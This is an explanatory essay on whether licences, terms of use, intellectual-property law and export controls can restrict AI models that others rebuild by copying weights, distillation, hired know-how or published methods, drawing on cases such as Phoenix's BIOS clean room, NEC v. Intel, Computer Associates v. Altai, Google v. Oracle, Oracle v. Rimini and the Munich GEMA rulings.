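# Can usage restrictions on an AI model bind capabilities that others independently rebuild?

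## What can be restricted, and four ways to rebuild a model

AI developers and governments set usage restrictions, which are rules on who may use a model and for what, through licences, terms of service or government orders. Suppose a company releases a language model under terms that forbid using it to write malware or train a competing model. A year later, a stranger who has never dealt with the company has a model that writes the same kinds of program and answers the same questions about as well. Whether the company's terms apply to the stranger's model depends on what the stranger took to build it and which branch of law the company can use.

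In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025), Henderson, a computer scientist, and Lemley, a law professor, found that every major developer of generative AI imposes restrictive terms, ranging from bans on disinformation to bans on building a rival. Developers had suspended some accounts, but none had yet sought damages or an injunction over a breach. Henderson and Lemley suspect this is because the terms might not hold up in court.

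### What a model consists of

A language model consists of a modest amount of ordinary program code and a very large file of numbers, called weights. A large model has billions of them, and almost everything the model can do is stored in them. The code turns a user's text into numbers, runs those through a long series of calculations with the weights, and turns the result back into text. In Henderson and Lemley's example for lay readers, matrix number 5 in layer 3 contains the values 0.1, 1.2 and so on.

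A developer typically starts with random weights and a huge body of text. The training program repeatedly has the model predict the next word of a passage, measures how far off the prediction was, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved it. The developer can strongly influence the model's behaviour by choosing the data and the method, but does not choose the value of any particular weight.

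A functional equivalent is a program or model that does what another does, even if it works differently inside. Two teams working independently can build models that translate equally well but have very different weights. This causes most of the difficulty in restricting rebuilt models, because the law mainly protects particular things, such as a text or a secret, while developers use their terms to try to control an ability.

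### Four routes to an equivalent

The most direct way to rebuild a model is to copy its weights. If the developer has published them, anyone can download them; otherwise, someone has to leak or steal them. The copier then has the original model with all its abilities and can train it further on new data (fine-tuning), which changes the weights and may remove safeguards. Henderson and Lemley observe that researchers regularly re-upload models and altered versions under different licences, so a later user may never have agreed to the original terms.

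In distillation, the rebuilder sends a model (the teacher) a large and varied set of questions, records the answers, and trains a second model (the student) on the pairs, without using the teacher's file. Researchers commonly use it to get most of a big model's performance out of a small, cheap one. The rebuilder doesn't need an account with the teacher's developer, because answers that other people recorded from the teacher circulate in public datasets, sometimes without anyone knowing that a model wrote them.

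People can also carry the means of rebuilding with them. An engineer who leaves a laboratory remembers which data helped and which expensive experiments failed. This know-how can save a lot of time, as the 1974 US Supreme Court case *Kewanee Oil v. Bicron* shows. Harshaw, a company that made radiation-detecting crystals, began working on them in 1949. By 1966, after spending more than a million dollars, it could grow one 17 inches across. Former employees founded a competitor, Bicron, in August 1969 or joined it later, and by April 1970 Bicron had grown a 17-inch crystal too. The trial court found that the former employees had used Harshaw's secrets, but barred them from using only 20 of the 40 that Harshaw claimed.

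The last way to rebuild a model is to work from publications. A developer or a university describes a model's design and training in a paper, and someone with enough computing power follows the description, filling in whatever the paper leaves out. The rebuilder takes only ideas. Even a developer that publishes no details reveals something by showing that its model works. The Supreme Court made this point about inventions generally in *Kewanee*, noting that a product on the market alerts competitors that a solution exists, and that the history of multiple discovery suggests somebody else would probably have found it fairly soon anyway.

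Real projects mix these routes. A team might work mostly from papers, hire two people from the original laboratory, and train its model on the original model's answers to gain the skills it still lacks. A court would then have to determine which parts of the result came from which route.

### Copyright: expression, and the proof of copying

Copyright restricts people from copying someone's expression, but it does not protect the underlying ideas or facts. Section 102(b) of the US Copyright Act excludes any "idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation, concept, principle, or discovery", however the author describes it, and the U.S. Copyright Office's *Circular 31* adds formulas and algorithms. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *17.4 Copyright—Subject Matter—Ideas and Expression* also excludes facts, such as the names and addresses in a telephone directory.

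The split goes back to *Baker v. Selden*, a nineteenth-century Supreme Court case about a book that explained a system of bookkeeping. The author's copyright covered his explanation, but anyone was free to use the system. CALI's *Limitations on Copyrightability*, a law casebook chapter, recounts that the Court compared him to the writer of a treatise on medicines who tries to use its copyright to stop others from making the medicines. Only a patent, if anything, could have given him exclusive use of the system.

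A model's ability to summarise a contract or find a bug looks like a system in this sense, so copyright would not protect it. The weights are a harder case, but Henderson and Lemley think they are probably unprotectable too, because no human author determined the individual numbers and because the numbers are functional, a procedure for turning inputs into outputs. Courts do protect object code, the ones and zeros of a finished program, which is just as unreadable. Henderson and Lemley distinguish it from weights because it is a mechanical translation of something a programmer wrote, and weights have no such original. This seems right to me as a reading of current doctrine, though it is a prediction about what courts will hold. *Shadow Derivatives*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*, places weights outside both familiar categories, as neither expressive works nor discrete inventions. The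 ordinary code that runs a model probably does qualify for copyright, but a rebuilder can easily replace it with other code.

Where there is protected expression, its owner still has to prove copying. In *Woodland v. Hill*, Judge Kenneth Lee (2025) explained the test used in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Direct evidence is rare, so courts infer copying from the defendant's access to the work and from similarities between the two works that suggest copying. Access means a reasonable possibility that the defendant saw the work, either because it circulated widely or because a chain of events connects it to the defendant. The owner must also show unlawful appropriation, meaning that the works are substantially similar in their protected expression.

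Rodney Woodland, a model and artist, had accused the musician Lil Nas X of imitating his Instagram photographs. Woodland's posts had drawn between eight and seventy-five likes each, on a platform with over a billion users, and the court held that being on the same platform showed only a "bare possibility" of access. It also found that the photographs were not similar enough. More important for rebuilders, the access requirement rests on the principle that independent creation (making the same or a similar work without relying on the earlier one) is a complete defence, even if the results are identical.

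A claimant who cannot show access must show similarities so striking that they preclude independent creation. According to Justia's *U.S. 9th Circuit Court of Appeals Opinion Summaries*, the trial court in a dispute over Victorian-era characters found that the similarities did not meet this standard. Independent creation does not depend on the second half of the inquiry, the Ninth Circuit's test for substantial similarity, which may change. Debevoise's *Copyright’s Big Year* (2026), a law firm's review, reports that several of the court's judges have sharply questioned part of that test.

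Computer scientists can test statistically whether one model's weights came from another's. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) tests the hypothesis that two models were trained from separate random starting weights. The method simulates alternative versions of each model, measures how alike the weights or internal activity of the real pair are compared with those versions, and computes how often chance alone would produce so close a match. It still works after one of the models has been extensively fine-tuned. A variant that matches the models' internal activity also resists deliberate disguise, but it doesn't give exact probabilities. A student model distilled from scratch has its own random starting weights, so the test should not link it to its teacher.

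These tests need both models' weights, and a rival with a closed model will not willingly hand over its own. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) presents tests that don't need the rival's weights. Models retain text from late in their training somewhat better than text from early on, so a developer that knows the order of its training data can look for traces of that order in another model's behaviour or writing. The paper's tests are resource-intensive, requiring either a lot of text from the suspect model or the retraining of several models.

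In a clean room, one team describes a program and a second team that never sees the original code writes a new one. The procedure is a way to prove independent creation. A copyright owner's rights also extend to derivative works, which recast or adapt protected expression, so a rebuilder who changes a great deal may still need permission.

### Contract, secrecy and export control

A contract binds only those who agreed to it, a rule lawyers call privity. Henderson and Lemley report that US courts generally enforce terms that a user has to click to accept, and that the Ninth Circuit refuses to enforce terms that are only posted on a website. A competitor that gets a dataset of model answers from a third party has not accepted the developer's terms, so the developer has no contract claim against it. The developer may have a claim against whoever shared the answers, if its terms forbade sharing,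 but that is often an individual with little money.

Federal copyright law may displace, or preempt, a contract claim that amounts to copyright under another name, even between the parties to the contract. Federal courts disagree about this. The Seventh Circuit held in 1996 that a contract claim is different in kind from a copyright claim because a contract requires agreement. In 2022, the Second Circuit threw out a contract claim against Google for copying song lyrics transcribed by the website Genius, which does not own the lyrics. Henderson and Lemley see a close parallel with distillation, since AI developers mostly don't own the answers they want to control either. They expect bans on competing models to fare worst and responsible-use terms to fare better. These terms prohibit harmful uses, and some licences require users to pass them on.

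Trade secret law binds people who took a secret improperly, or who use it knowing that someone else took it improperly. The federal definition, in the U.S. Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021), lists theft and breach of a duty of secrecy as improper means and expressly excludes reverse engineering and independent derivation. Liability depends on how the defendant actually obtained the secret. The Justice Department's *Criminal Resource Manual 1136. Defenses* states that a defendant cannot avoid liability by showing that reverse engineering *could* have revealed it.

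Unlike the private rights, export controls are enforced by the state, and they apply even if the developer owns nothing. They limit what people and companies within a state's jurisdiction may send or disclose abroad. US rules also apply to some American technology after it has left the country. But if a foreign laboratory trains an equivalent model from its own knowledge and data, on chips that the rules don't cover, there is no export for the government to forbid.

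### Patents, and why they seldom settle the matter

Of the private rights discussed here, only a patent can be enforced against someone who rebuilds independently. *Kewanee* describes patent law as a barrier and trade secret law as a sieve. A patent holder can stop someone who worked out the invention alone without ever having heard of it.

Prior users have a narrow defence under the U.S. Code's *Title 35—Patents*. A defendant must prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it was already using the method commercially and in good faith in the United States at least a year before the patent application or a qualifying earlier disclosure. The defendant can transfer the defence only together with the business it belongs to, and the defence fails if the defendant got the method from the patent holder. Until 2011 it covered only methods of doing business, and Hartmann (2013) notes in *The New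 Prior User Rights Defense* that litigants rarely relied on it. The defence won't help an outsider who starts rebuilding a model after the original is released.

One reason developers don't patent their models is that a patent requires disclosure. An applicant has to describe the invention well enough for a skilled person to reproduce it, and anyone may use it once the patent expires. A company that regards its training methods as its main advantage may prefer to keep them secret. The majority in *Kewanee* thought it very unlikely that an inventor with a clearly patentable invention would choose secrecy. Justice Marshall, who agreed with the outcome, had no doubt that some would, because a secret can last forever. Marshall's view seems more realistic for AI laboratories. An inventor who uses a method commercially for more than a year without applying also loses the right to patent it.

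Patent eligibility has been another obstacle, though a smaller one lately. US law does not allow patents on abstract ideas, and examiners had often rejected machine-learning claims on that ground. In September 2025 a patent office review panel departed from that practice in *Ex parte Desjardins*. The application came from Google's DeepMind and concerned a training method, according to Lando & Anastasi's *USPTO Reaffirms Patent Eligibility For AI Innovations* (2025). Cooley's *Ex parte Desjardins* (2025) interprets the test as whether a claim improves the model itself or merely applies a model to a new task. By February 2026 the office was treating such inventions more favourably than it had in years, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Patent Eligibility Has Shifted With One Machine-Learning Case* (2026). The courts make the final decision on validity, however, and the law firm Quinn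 Emanuel considers it unsettled how they will reconcile *Desjardins* with *Recentive*, a stricter ruling from the appeals court that hears patent cases. The *Desjardins* panel also left in place a separate rejection of DeepMind's application for obviousness.

A valid patent can still be hard to use. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Eyes on AI* asks how anyone would detect infringement of a training patent when the training happens in private. A patent on one training method also doesn't stop a rebuilder from getting the same ability by another method. Patents are territorial, so a US patent on a method doesn't cover training done wholly abroad, although bringing the result into the United States may raise separate questions.

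Each route raises a different question under each of the five tools:

| Route | Copyright | Contract | Trade secret | Patent | Export control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the weights | Are weights expression at all? | Did this copier accept the licence? | Is a leaked file still secret? | Does running the model use a patented method? | Who sent the file abroad? |
| Distilling the outputs | Does anyone own the answers? | Does a ban bind someone who found the answers online? | Is asking questions ever improper? | Does the student's training use a patented method? | Is an answer to a foreign user an export? |
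| Know-how carried by people | Did the engineer reproduce code or only the method? | What did the engineer promise on leaving? | Where does skill end and a secret begin? | Did the old employer patent the method? | Does advising a foreign laboratory count? |
| Publications | How close is the new code to the published code? | Did the paper's code come with terms? | What did the paper leave out? | Did the authors patent what they published? | Can an order reach a model built abroad? |

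## The PC BIOS, NEC v. Intel and Altai: programs rewritten in a clean room

IBM built its Personal Computer, introduced in 1981, mostly from parts that anyone could buy. The main exception was the BIOS (basic input/output system), a program of about eight kilobytes on a permanent memory chip. The BIOS started the machine and did small jobs for other programs, such as reading a key press or fetching data from a disk. Those programs called it at fixed places and expected particular results, so a rival computer could run IBM PC software reliably only if its own BIOS behaved the same way.

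IBM printed the full code of the BIOS in a reference manual, so the code was not a trade secret, but IBM still held the copyright. In 1983 a federal appeals court held in *Apple v. Franklin* that copyright protects object code, including the programs that operate the machine. IBM soon accused several PC clone makers of copying its BIOS directly. Two, Eagle Computer and Corona Data Systems, settled in 1984 and agreed to stop using the disputed code.

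### How Compaq and Phoenix did it

Compaq's lawyers warned that anyone who had looked at IBM's code, even briefly, could compromise the project, so Compaq split the work between two people. One read the code and described what it did. The other, who had never seen the code, wrote a new BIOS from that description.

Phoenix Technologies wanted a BIOS that it could license to other manufacturers. It followed a stricter version of the procedure in 1983 and early 1984:

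1. Engineers read IBM's listing and worked out what each part of the BIOS did.
2. They wrote a specification of the interface, which covered matters such as the points at which other programs call the BIOS and the tables of characters it uses. They put none of IBM's code in it.
3. A programmer who had never seen the listing wrote new code from the specification. Phoenix chose someone who knew a Texas Instruments processor and had not programmed the Intel chip in the IBM PC. (Some accounts mention several such programmers.)
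4. Phoenix kept the memos that passed between the two sides, so that it could show a court everything the programmer had had to work from.

Advent of Computing (2019), a podcast on computer history, describes the inexperienced programmer and the paper trail as the precautions that Phoenix added to Compaq's method.

These steps leave a copyright owner little chance of proving access, because the memos show that the programmer saw only a description of unprotected functions. The procedure can fail if the specification is very detailed, since it could then carry over the original program's structure as well as its functions. A Texas federal judge remarked in 1978 that turning a detailed description of someone's solution, such as a flowchart, into code would probably infringe.

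Phoenix began licensing its BIOS in 1984. According to Hackaday's *Clone Wars* (2026), Hewlett-Packard, Tandy and AT&T paid a $290,000 fee, which included insurance from The Hartford. Hackaday adds that IBM sued Phoenix and lost, but there appears to be no reported decision. History of Information's *Phoenix Technologies Produces the First Commercially Available IBM PC Compatible ROM Bios* describes the clean room as preparation for lawsuits that Phoenix expected. The BIOS clones are therefore good evidence of what careful companies and their insurers believed the law allowed, but not of what a court would have decided.

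A laboratory that trains a model from a published paper is in much the same position as Phoenix's programmer, except that the original developer wrote the specification it works from.

### Copying a program in order to read it

Compaq and Phoenix could read IBM's code in a manual, but most companies distribute only object code. To study object code, an engineer usually has to copy it into a computer and disassemble it, which means translating it back into a readable form. The copy may infringe copyright even if the finished product contains none of the original code. Two Ninth Circuit decisions dealt with this problem under fair use, the US doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's permission.

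In *Sega v. Accolade*, the game publisher Accolade wanted to sell cartridges for Sega's Genesis console without a licence. Its engineers disassembled the code in Sega's cartridges, worked out what the console required of a game, and described those requirements in a manual for Accolade's programmers. The trial judge ruled against Accolade in 1992. According to Microprocessor Report, she presumed that Accolade's use of the code was unfair because its purpose was commercial, and she noted that Congress had explicitly allowed reverse engineering in the law on chip layouts but not in the Copyright Act. She also said that Accolade could have used a clean room.

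The Ninth Circuit reversed her decision later that year. It held that disassembly is fair use when it is the only way to reach the unprotected ideas and functions in a program and the copier has a legitimate reason to seek them. It also rejected the suggestion about the clean room, because a clean team needs a specification and someone had to disassemble Sega's code to write one.

*Sony v. Connectix*, decided in 2000, involved more copying. Connectix sold a program that let people play PlayStation games on a Macintosh. While developing it, Connectix's engineers repeatedly copied and ran the BIOS from Sony's console, but the finished program contained none of Sony's code. Sony argued that the engineers could have made fewer copies. The Ninth Circuit held that fair use did not depend on choosing the more laborious method, and lifted the trial court's injunction. It accepted that Sony might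 lose console sales, but regarded Connectix as a legitimate competitor in the market for machines that play PlayStation games.

After these decisions, someone rebuilding a program in the western states could copy the original to learn how it worked, as long as the finished product contained none of the protected code. Neither decision depended on a contract that forbade reverse engineering, which is the issue in *SAS v. World Programming*.

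### NEC v. Intel: a clean room as an experiment

A rebuilt program can resemble the original even if nobody copied it, because both have to do the same job on the same hardware. NEC used a clean room to prove this in *NEC v. Intel*, a dispute about processors.

NEC launched its V20 and V30 chips in March 1984 as drop-in replacements for Intel's 8088 and 8086, according to *Intel vs NEC* (Babbage, 2023). NEC's chips therefore had to carry out the same instructions as Intel's. A single instruction, such as moving a number from one register to another, may take five to ten smaller steps inside the processor, and the list of those steps is called microcode. NEC asked a federal court to declare that Intel's microcode copyrights were invalid or that NEC had not infringed them, and Intel counterclaimed for infringement.

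NEC first argued that microcode was part of the hardware and so was not a computer program. The Los Angeles Times (1988) explained that if this argument succeeded, NEC could claim that its patent licence from Intel was all the permission it needed. Judge Ingram had already rejected the argument in the Northern District of California's *NEC Corp. v. Intel Corp* (1986), and Judge William Gray, who later took over the case, also rejected it in the same court's *NEC Corp. v. Intel Corp* (1989). NEC also objected that many individual sequences were too short and obvious to deserve protection. Gray replied that anyone can chop a poem or a novel into pieces that show little creativity, and that the microcode as a whole was original enough.

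He postponed until the infringement stage the question of whether the hardware allowed only a few ways of writing the microcode. He put the burden of proving such limits on NEC, the alleged infringer.

Tech Monitor reported that, for the trial, an engineer received the hardware and wrote microcode for it without access to either company's version. NEC had not developed its commercial microcode this way, so the exercise served as a control. If someone who had never seen Intel's code produced something similar, similarity alone could not show that NEC had copied. NEC said the result was very similar to Intel's code, while Intel saw significant differences.

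Gray agreed with NEC and found no infringement. According to Knowledge (XXG)'s *Clean-room design*, an encyclopedia article, he concluded that certain routines were alike because compatibility constrained them, so they probably had no creative element. He also ruled that Intel had forfeited its copyrights by letting chips go out without a copyright notice, though Tech Monitor considered this comparatively minor given the main finding. The Los Angeles Times' *Intel Loses NEC Trial but Claims Anti-Piracy Victory* reported that Intel still claimed a success because the court had confirmed that copyright covers microcode.

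One engineer's work is a small sample, and the inference is strongest for short routines on hardware that leaves little choice. Two people writing a long program independently will normally make many different decisions, so close resemblance throughout would be hard to explain without copying. Shared bugs are also stronger evidence of copying than shared solutions, because the hardware doesn't require them.

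### Altai: stolen code and a rewrite

In *Computer Associates v. Altai*, the same company first sold a program that contained copied code and then replaced it with a rewritten version.

Computer Associates sold CA-SCHEDULER, a program that controlled when an IBM mainframe ran each job. These mainframes could use any of three operating systems, so the company put all the code that depended on the operating system into a component called ADAPTER. The rest of the program sent its requests to ADAPTER, which translated them for the customer's operating system.

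Altai's competing scheduler, ZEKE, ran on only one of the systems. In late 1983 Altai decided to produce a version for another, and James Williams, who later became its president, recruited his friend Claude Arney from Computer Associates. Arney knew ADAPTER well, and when he left in January 1984 he took copies of its source code, knowingly breaching his employment agreements. He persuaded Williams that ZEKE needed its own compatibility component, without mentioning where he got the idea, and wrote two versions of it in about four months. Roughly 30% of the resulting program, OSCAR 3.4, came from ADAPTER. The trial court accepted that nobody else at Altai knew Arney had the code.

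Computer Associates learned of the copying in July 1988 and sued the next month. Williams asked Arney which sections he had taken, but did not look at the ADAPTER code. He then organised a rewrite on the advice of lawyers. Altai locked the ADAPTER code away, excluded Arney from the rewrite, and assigned it to eight programmers who had not worked on OSCAR 3.4. Williams gave them a description of the operating system services that ZEKE used. The programmers could keep whatever Arney had written himself but had to replace what he had copied. The work took about six months and ended in November 1989. Altai sold the new version, OSCAR 3.5, to new customers and sent it free to existing ones.

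The two versions had very different outcomes in the Second Circuit's *Computer Associates International, Inc. v. Altai, Inc.* (1992). By then Altai had accepted liability for OSCAR 3.4 and no longer contested the award of $364,444, which combined Computer Associates' losses with a share of Altai's profits. The later rewrite did not reduce that award. For OSCAR 3.5, Computer Associates argued that Altai had replaced the code but kept ADAPTER's structure, including how its modules fitted together and what information they passed to each other.

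Copyright in a novel can cover more than the exact words, and the court accepted that the same is true of programs. It still had to decide how much of a program's structure was protected. In *Whelan v. Jaslow* (1986), another appeals court had treated a program's overall purpose as its idea and everything not necessary to that purpose as expression. The program in that case managed a dental laboratory, so almost every choice about how to organise it could qualify for protection. The Second Circuit thought this too broad, because a program contains many ideas at many levels. It recommended a test in three steps:

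- **Abstraction.** The court takes the older program apart and describes it at increasing levels of generality, from the individual instructions, through the modules, to the overall purpose.
- **Filtration.** At each level, the court removes whatever copyright does not protect. This includes structure that efficiency requires, structure that outside factors require (such as the hardware or the other programs it must work with), and anything in the public domain.
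- **Comparison.** The court compares what remains with the newer program. It asks whether the defendant copied any of it, and how important the copied part is to the older program as a whole.

The court's reason for filtering out efficient structure resembles the reasoning in *NEC*. Programmers generally look for the most efficient design, and some tasks have only a few efficient designs, so people working separately may well arrive at the same one. Such similarity is as much evidence of independent creation as of copying.

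The test left almost nothing to compare in OSCAR 3.5. The trial judge had found virtually no identical lines of code. Only a few of the parameter lists (the information that modules exchange) and macros (single instructions that set off a series of operations) resembled protected parts of ADAPTER. The operating system and the applications that both programs had to work with determined the services they both requested, and the organisation charts were too simple to count. The appeals court affirmed that OSCAR 3.5 did not infringe.

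Altai won because the new team's program, OSCAR 3.5, shared very little protected expression with ADAPTER. It did not win by proving independent creation, since both courts assumed that it had access to ADAPTER while it was writing OSCAR 3.5. A rebuilder can therefore succeed even after the original has contaminated the project, if the rewrite is thorough enough.

Butler (1992), in *Pragmatism in Software Copyright*, objected that the opinion failed to establish a coherent doctrine. The test does leave a lot to the judge. Two judges could reasonably disagree about which parts of a design are needed for efficiency, and the court itself described such cases as highly fact specific. But with filtration, judges decide a narrower question than they did under *Whelan*, and programmers can give evidence on it.

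### The trade secret claim, and what a clean room can prove

Computer Associates had also sued over its trade secrets. The trial judge dismissed this claim as preempted by the Copyright Act, and in June 1992 the Second Circuit agreed. That December, after a rehearing and with one judge dissenting, the Second Circuit held that the Act did not preempt the claim, because taking a secret in breach of confidence involves a wrong that copying alone does not.

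The court also held that OSCAR 3.5 might still contain secrets that Arney had brought with him, even though it contained no protected expression. Altai had started the rewrite because of the lawsuit, so it already knew about Arney's theft. That knowledge could make Altai liable for any secrets that remained in the new version. OSCAR 3.5 kept the separate compatibility component that Arney had suggested, for example, but no court decided whether that or anything else in the design was a secret.

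The claim eventually failed because Computer Associates had sued too late. Texas law allowed two years from the first use of a secret. Altai first used the code in 1985, and Computer Associates sued in 1988. It argued that the period should start only when it could have discovered the theft. The Texas Supreme Court rejected this argument in *Computer Associates International, Inc. v. Altai, Inc* (1996), because it thought ordinary document logs could have revealed that Arney had left with a stack of printed code. The court acknowledged that 39 other states and the District of Columbia had adopted a statute that starts the period on discovery. In most other states, then, the claim over OSCAR 3.5 would probably have gone ahead. The Second Circuit upheld the dismissal in *Computer Associates International, Inc. v. Altai, Inc* (1996) after the Texas ruling.

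Companies now also use clean rooms to defend against trade secret claims. The Sedona Conference's *Commentary on the Use of Clean Rooms* (2025), draft guidance from a group of trade secret lawyers, recommends them when a company hires a competitor's former employee or has seen confidential information in failed merger talks. Courts sometimes order them as a remedy. The specification has to meet a stricter standard than in a copyright case. Phoenix's engineers could describe everything that IBM's BIOS did, since IBM had published the code. If the original contains secrets that the company has no right to use, the people who write the specification must leave them out and not draw on them, because writing new code for a stolen method doesn't make its use lawful.

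In its commentary, the Sedona Conference says that a company does not need a clean room to prove that it worked independently, and that having one does not settle the matter. It says the outcome depends on the facts and on whether people followed the procedure. Lacking a clean room can still hurt a defendant's case. In *Adacel v. Adsync*, a 2020 Florida case that the commentary cites, the judge let the plaintiffs' expert point out that the defendant had not used this accepted method.

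Even a perfect clean room is no defence to patent infringement and does not release anyone from a contract. It also requires a credible claim that the programmer has never seen the original, which is hard to make if the programmer is an AI model trained on public code, as in the rewrite of the chardet library with Claude Code.

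## Google v. Oracle and Oracle v. Rimini: when a replacement is a derivative work

A rebuilder generally needs the copyright owner's permission to make a derivative work, which *Title 17* of the U.S. Code defines as a work "based upon one or more preexisting works". The definition covers translations, film versions, abridgments and any other form in which someone recasts, transforms or adapts a work. It also covers a revised or annotated edition if the changes as a whole are original.

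The definition of a derivative work doesn't specify how much of the older work must be in the new one. Almost every program builds on earlier programs, and in ordinary speech a language model trained on another model's answers is "based upon" it. If that were enough, a developer could claim control over every model that had learned anything from its own. Oracle, which owns the Java platform and the PeopleSoft business programs, fought two cases that bear on this question. *Google v. Oracle* concerned a replacement that contained a small amount of copied code, and *Oracle v. Rimini* concerned programs that contained no copied code but worked only with Oracle's software.

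### Google v. Oracle: new code behind old names

In 2005 Google bought a startup called Android and began planning a software platform for phones. About six million programmers already knew Java, and Google wanted them to be able to write Android applications without much retraining. After talks with Sun Microsystems, which then owned Java, broke down, Google built its own platform. About a hundred engineers spent more than three years on it and wrote millions of lines of code. Google also copied about 11,500 lines from Java SE, Sun's platform for desktop and laptop computers. Oracle bought Sun in 2010 and sued Google soon afterwards.

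The copied lines in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Google LLC v. Oracle America, Inc.* (2021) were declarations, which name tasks and organize them into classes and packages. In Justice Breyer's example, a programmer who wants the larger of two numbers types java.lang.Math.max(4, 6). The declaration connects that command to the task max, in the class Math, in the package java.lang. Separate "implementing code" then compares the numbers.

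Google wrote all its own implementing code and, for most packages, its own declarations. For 37 packages it copied Sun's declarations, including Sun's names and groupings. The copied code came to 11,500 lines, which was virtually all the declarations needed to call up hundreds of tasks, but only 0.4% of the 2.86 million lines in Sun's interface.

The trial judge ruled that the declarations were a method of operation, which copyright doesn't protect. The Federal Circuit reversed him, because Google could have invented its own names and groupings. A jury then found fair use, and the Federal Circuit reversed that as well. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled for Google by six votes to two. It assumed for the sake of argument that Oracle could copyright the declarations, and held that Google's copying was fair use in any case. It gave four reasons:

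- **The nature of the work.** The declarations were bound up with an unprotected way of organising tasks. Much of their value came from the time that programmers had spent learning them.
- **The purpose.** Google used them to build a new platform for a different kind of device.
- **The amount.** Google took what programmers needed in order to use their existing skills. The Federal Circuit had thought that 170 lines would have been enough, but the Court considered this too narrow a view of Google's aim.
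- **The market.** Android was not a substitute for Java SE, which ran mainly on laptops and desktops, and Sun had repeatedly failed to break into phones.

The market reasoning would not help most people who rebuild a language model, because they usually compete with the original for the same customers. But they may need the fair use defence for little of what they build. A rebuilder might copy the format in which customers' software sends requests to the original model, so that customers can switch easily. That format resembles Sun's declarations. The ability to answer the requests is in the weights, which correspond to the implementing code. Google's implementing code wasn't at issue in the Supreme Court, and the trial judge had written that anyone may write their own code to do exactly the same tasks.

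### Oracle v. Rimini: working only with the original

Rimini Street sells support for Oracle's software in competition with Oracle. Its customers use Oracle's PeopleSoft for jobs such as payroll and recruitment, and Rimini writes files that fix or update the program. Oracle sued in 2010, and the courts found that Rimini had infringed by copying Oracle's software onto its own systems and using one customer's copy to serve others. Rimini changed its methods and asked a court to declare the new process lawful.

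After a trial without a jury, the federal district court in Nevada found that a limited number of Rimini's files contained Oracle's code, and Rimini did not contest that finding on appeal. The judge also treated other files as derivative works because they worked only with PeopleSoft, even if they contained none of Oracle's code. Rimini said thousands of its files fit this description.

The Ninth Circuit rejected that approach in *Oracle Int'l Corp. v. Rimini St., Inc.* (2024). Judge Bumatay observed that the statute's examples of derivative works, such as translations and abridgments, all incorporate the original. He concluded that a derivative work must substantially incorporate protected expression from the earlier work. A program may work only with another program yet contain none of it.

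Incorporation can be literal, as when someone copies code, or nonliteral. The opinion contrasts two older video game cases. In the first, the Game Genie sat between a Nintendo cartridge and the console and changed a single byte of data. It was useless without a Nintendo game, but it was not a derivative work because it contained none of the game's expression. In the second, a distributor sold extra levels for *Duke Nukem 3D*. The levels only referred to the game's art files and did not contain them, but the court held that they were derivative works because they continued the game's story, including its plot, characters and setting.

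The Ninth Circuit did not decide which nonliteral parts of PeopleSoft were protected, because the parties had not argued the point. A court that has to decide this could use something like the filtration test from *Altai*.

The Ninth Circuit also considered Rimini's automated tools, which produced an update in one customer's system and delivered it to others. Rimini pointed out that its staff could have recreated the same file separately for each customer, which the trial judge had said would be lawful. The court answered that the method still mattered because the tools might make extra copies of Oracle's protected expression. By the same reasoning, a model does not infringe merely because it performs identically to another, but a rebuilder who copied protected material cannot excuse the copying by showing that a lawful method would have produced the same model.

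The Ninth Circuit's definition stands, but no court went on to apply it to Rimini's files, so there is no worked example of how much nonliteral copying is enough. The case returned to Nevada, and the companies settled on July 7, 2025, without admitting liability, according to Rimini Street's *Commitments and Contingencies*. Oracle paid back about $37.9 million of the $58.7 million in legal fees and costs that Rimini had paid it. The district court put the case on hold on July 18. Rimini has to stop supporting PeopleSoft by July 31, 2028, and the parties will then ask the court to dismiss the case. Rimini had announced in July 2024, before it won the appeal, that it would leave the PeopleSoft business.

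### GEMA and Getty: are the training works in the weights?

A court cannot check a model's weights for a text or picture used in training the way it checks two programs for shared code, so it needs another way to decide whether the weights incorporate that work. Courts in Munich and London reached different results in November 2025.

The Munich case concerned nine German song lyrics, including Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer" and Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken". GEMA, a society that manages music rights, sued two OpenAI companies. OpenAI had trained its models on the lyrics. When GEMA's lawyers asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as what the words of a given song were, it returned altered versions of the lyrics. For some tests, the lawyers used custom chatbots with web search switched off, so those answers could not have come from a website. They had also told each of these chatbots that it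 was an expert who could recite lyrics correctly and in full.

In *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), the Munich Regional Court (LG München I) found for GEMA on most points. It held that comparing the original lyrics with the model's answers to simple prompts could prove that the model had memorised the lyrics. It also held that the memorised lyrics were a reproduction under German law because they were physically fixed in the model and a user could retrieve them. The court reached this conclusion even though the text was spread across the model's parameters and nobody could point to a separate record of it.

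German law allows some copying for text and data mining, the computer analysis of large collections of works. The court accepted that this exception covered copies made while assembling the training data, but not the copies in the model. The law firm CMS explains that the training took in the lyrics themselves, not just abstract information about them. The court also held OpenAI responsible for the answers because users had not provoked them with elaborate prompts.

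The Munich court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the nine lyrics in its models, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. OpenAI's appeal was still pending on July 31, 2026, according to *KI-Urteil* (2026), a report by the German music site laut.de. That day the same court also ruled largely for GEMA against the music generator Suno. Its judgment, which was not final either, prohibited Suno from storing five songs and the chorus of a sixth as parameters in a model in Germany (LG München I, 2026).

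*Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a guest post on copyright and AI training, objects that the court in the first Munich judgment inferred copying from fragments as short as a 25-word chorus. It argues that a model's potential to produce a text doesn't necessarily mean that the model stores it, and cites an estimate that language models store only about 3.6 bits per parameter. But at that rate a model with 100 billion parameters could hold about 45 gigabytes, far more than the lyrics of nine songs. The estimate gives good reason to doubt that a model contains everything it was trained on, but much less reason to doubt that it contains a famous lyric that appears on many websites. The court itself described frequent repetition in the training data as one cause of memorisation.

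GEMA's tests in the Suno case were less direct. Its staff and lawyers gave the generator each song's title, style and original lyrics. They ran the prompt for "Atemlos durch die Nacht" 176 times and the one for "Mambo No. 5" four times, and GEMA said it picked the most striking results. Repeated attempts make a chance resemblance more likely, and the prompts already contained the lyrics. But they did not contain the melody, so a close match in the melody would still need explaining.

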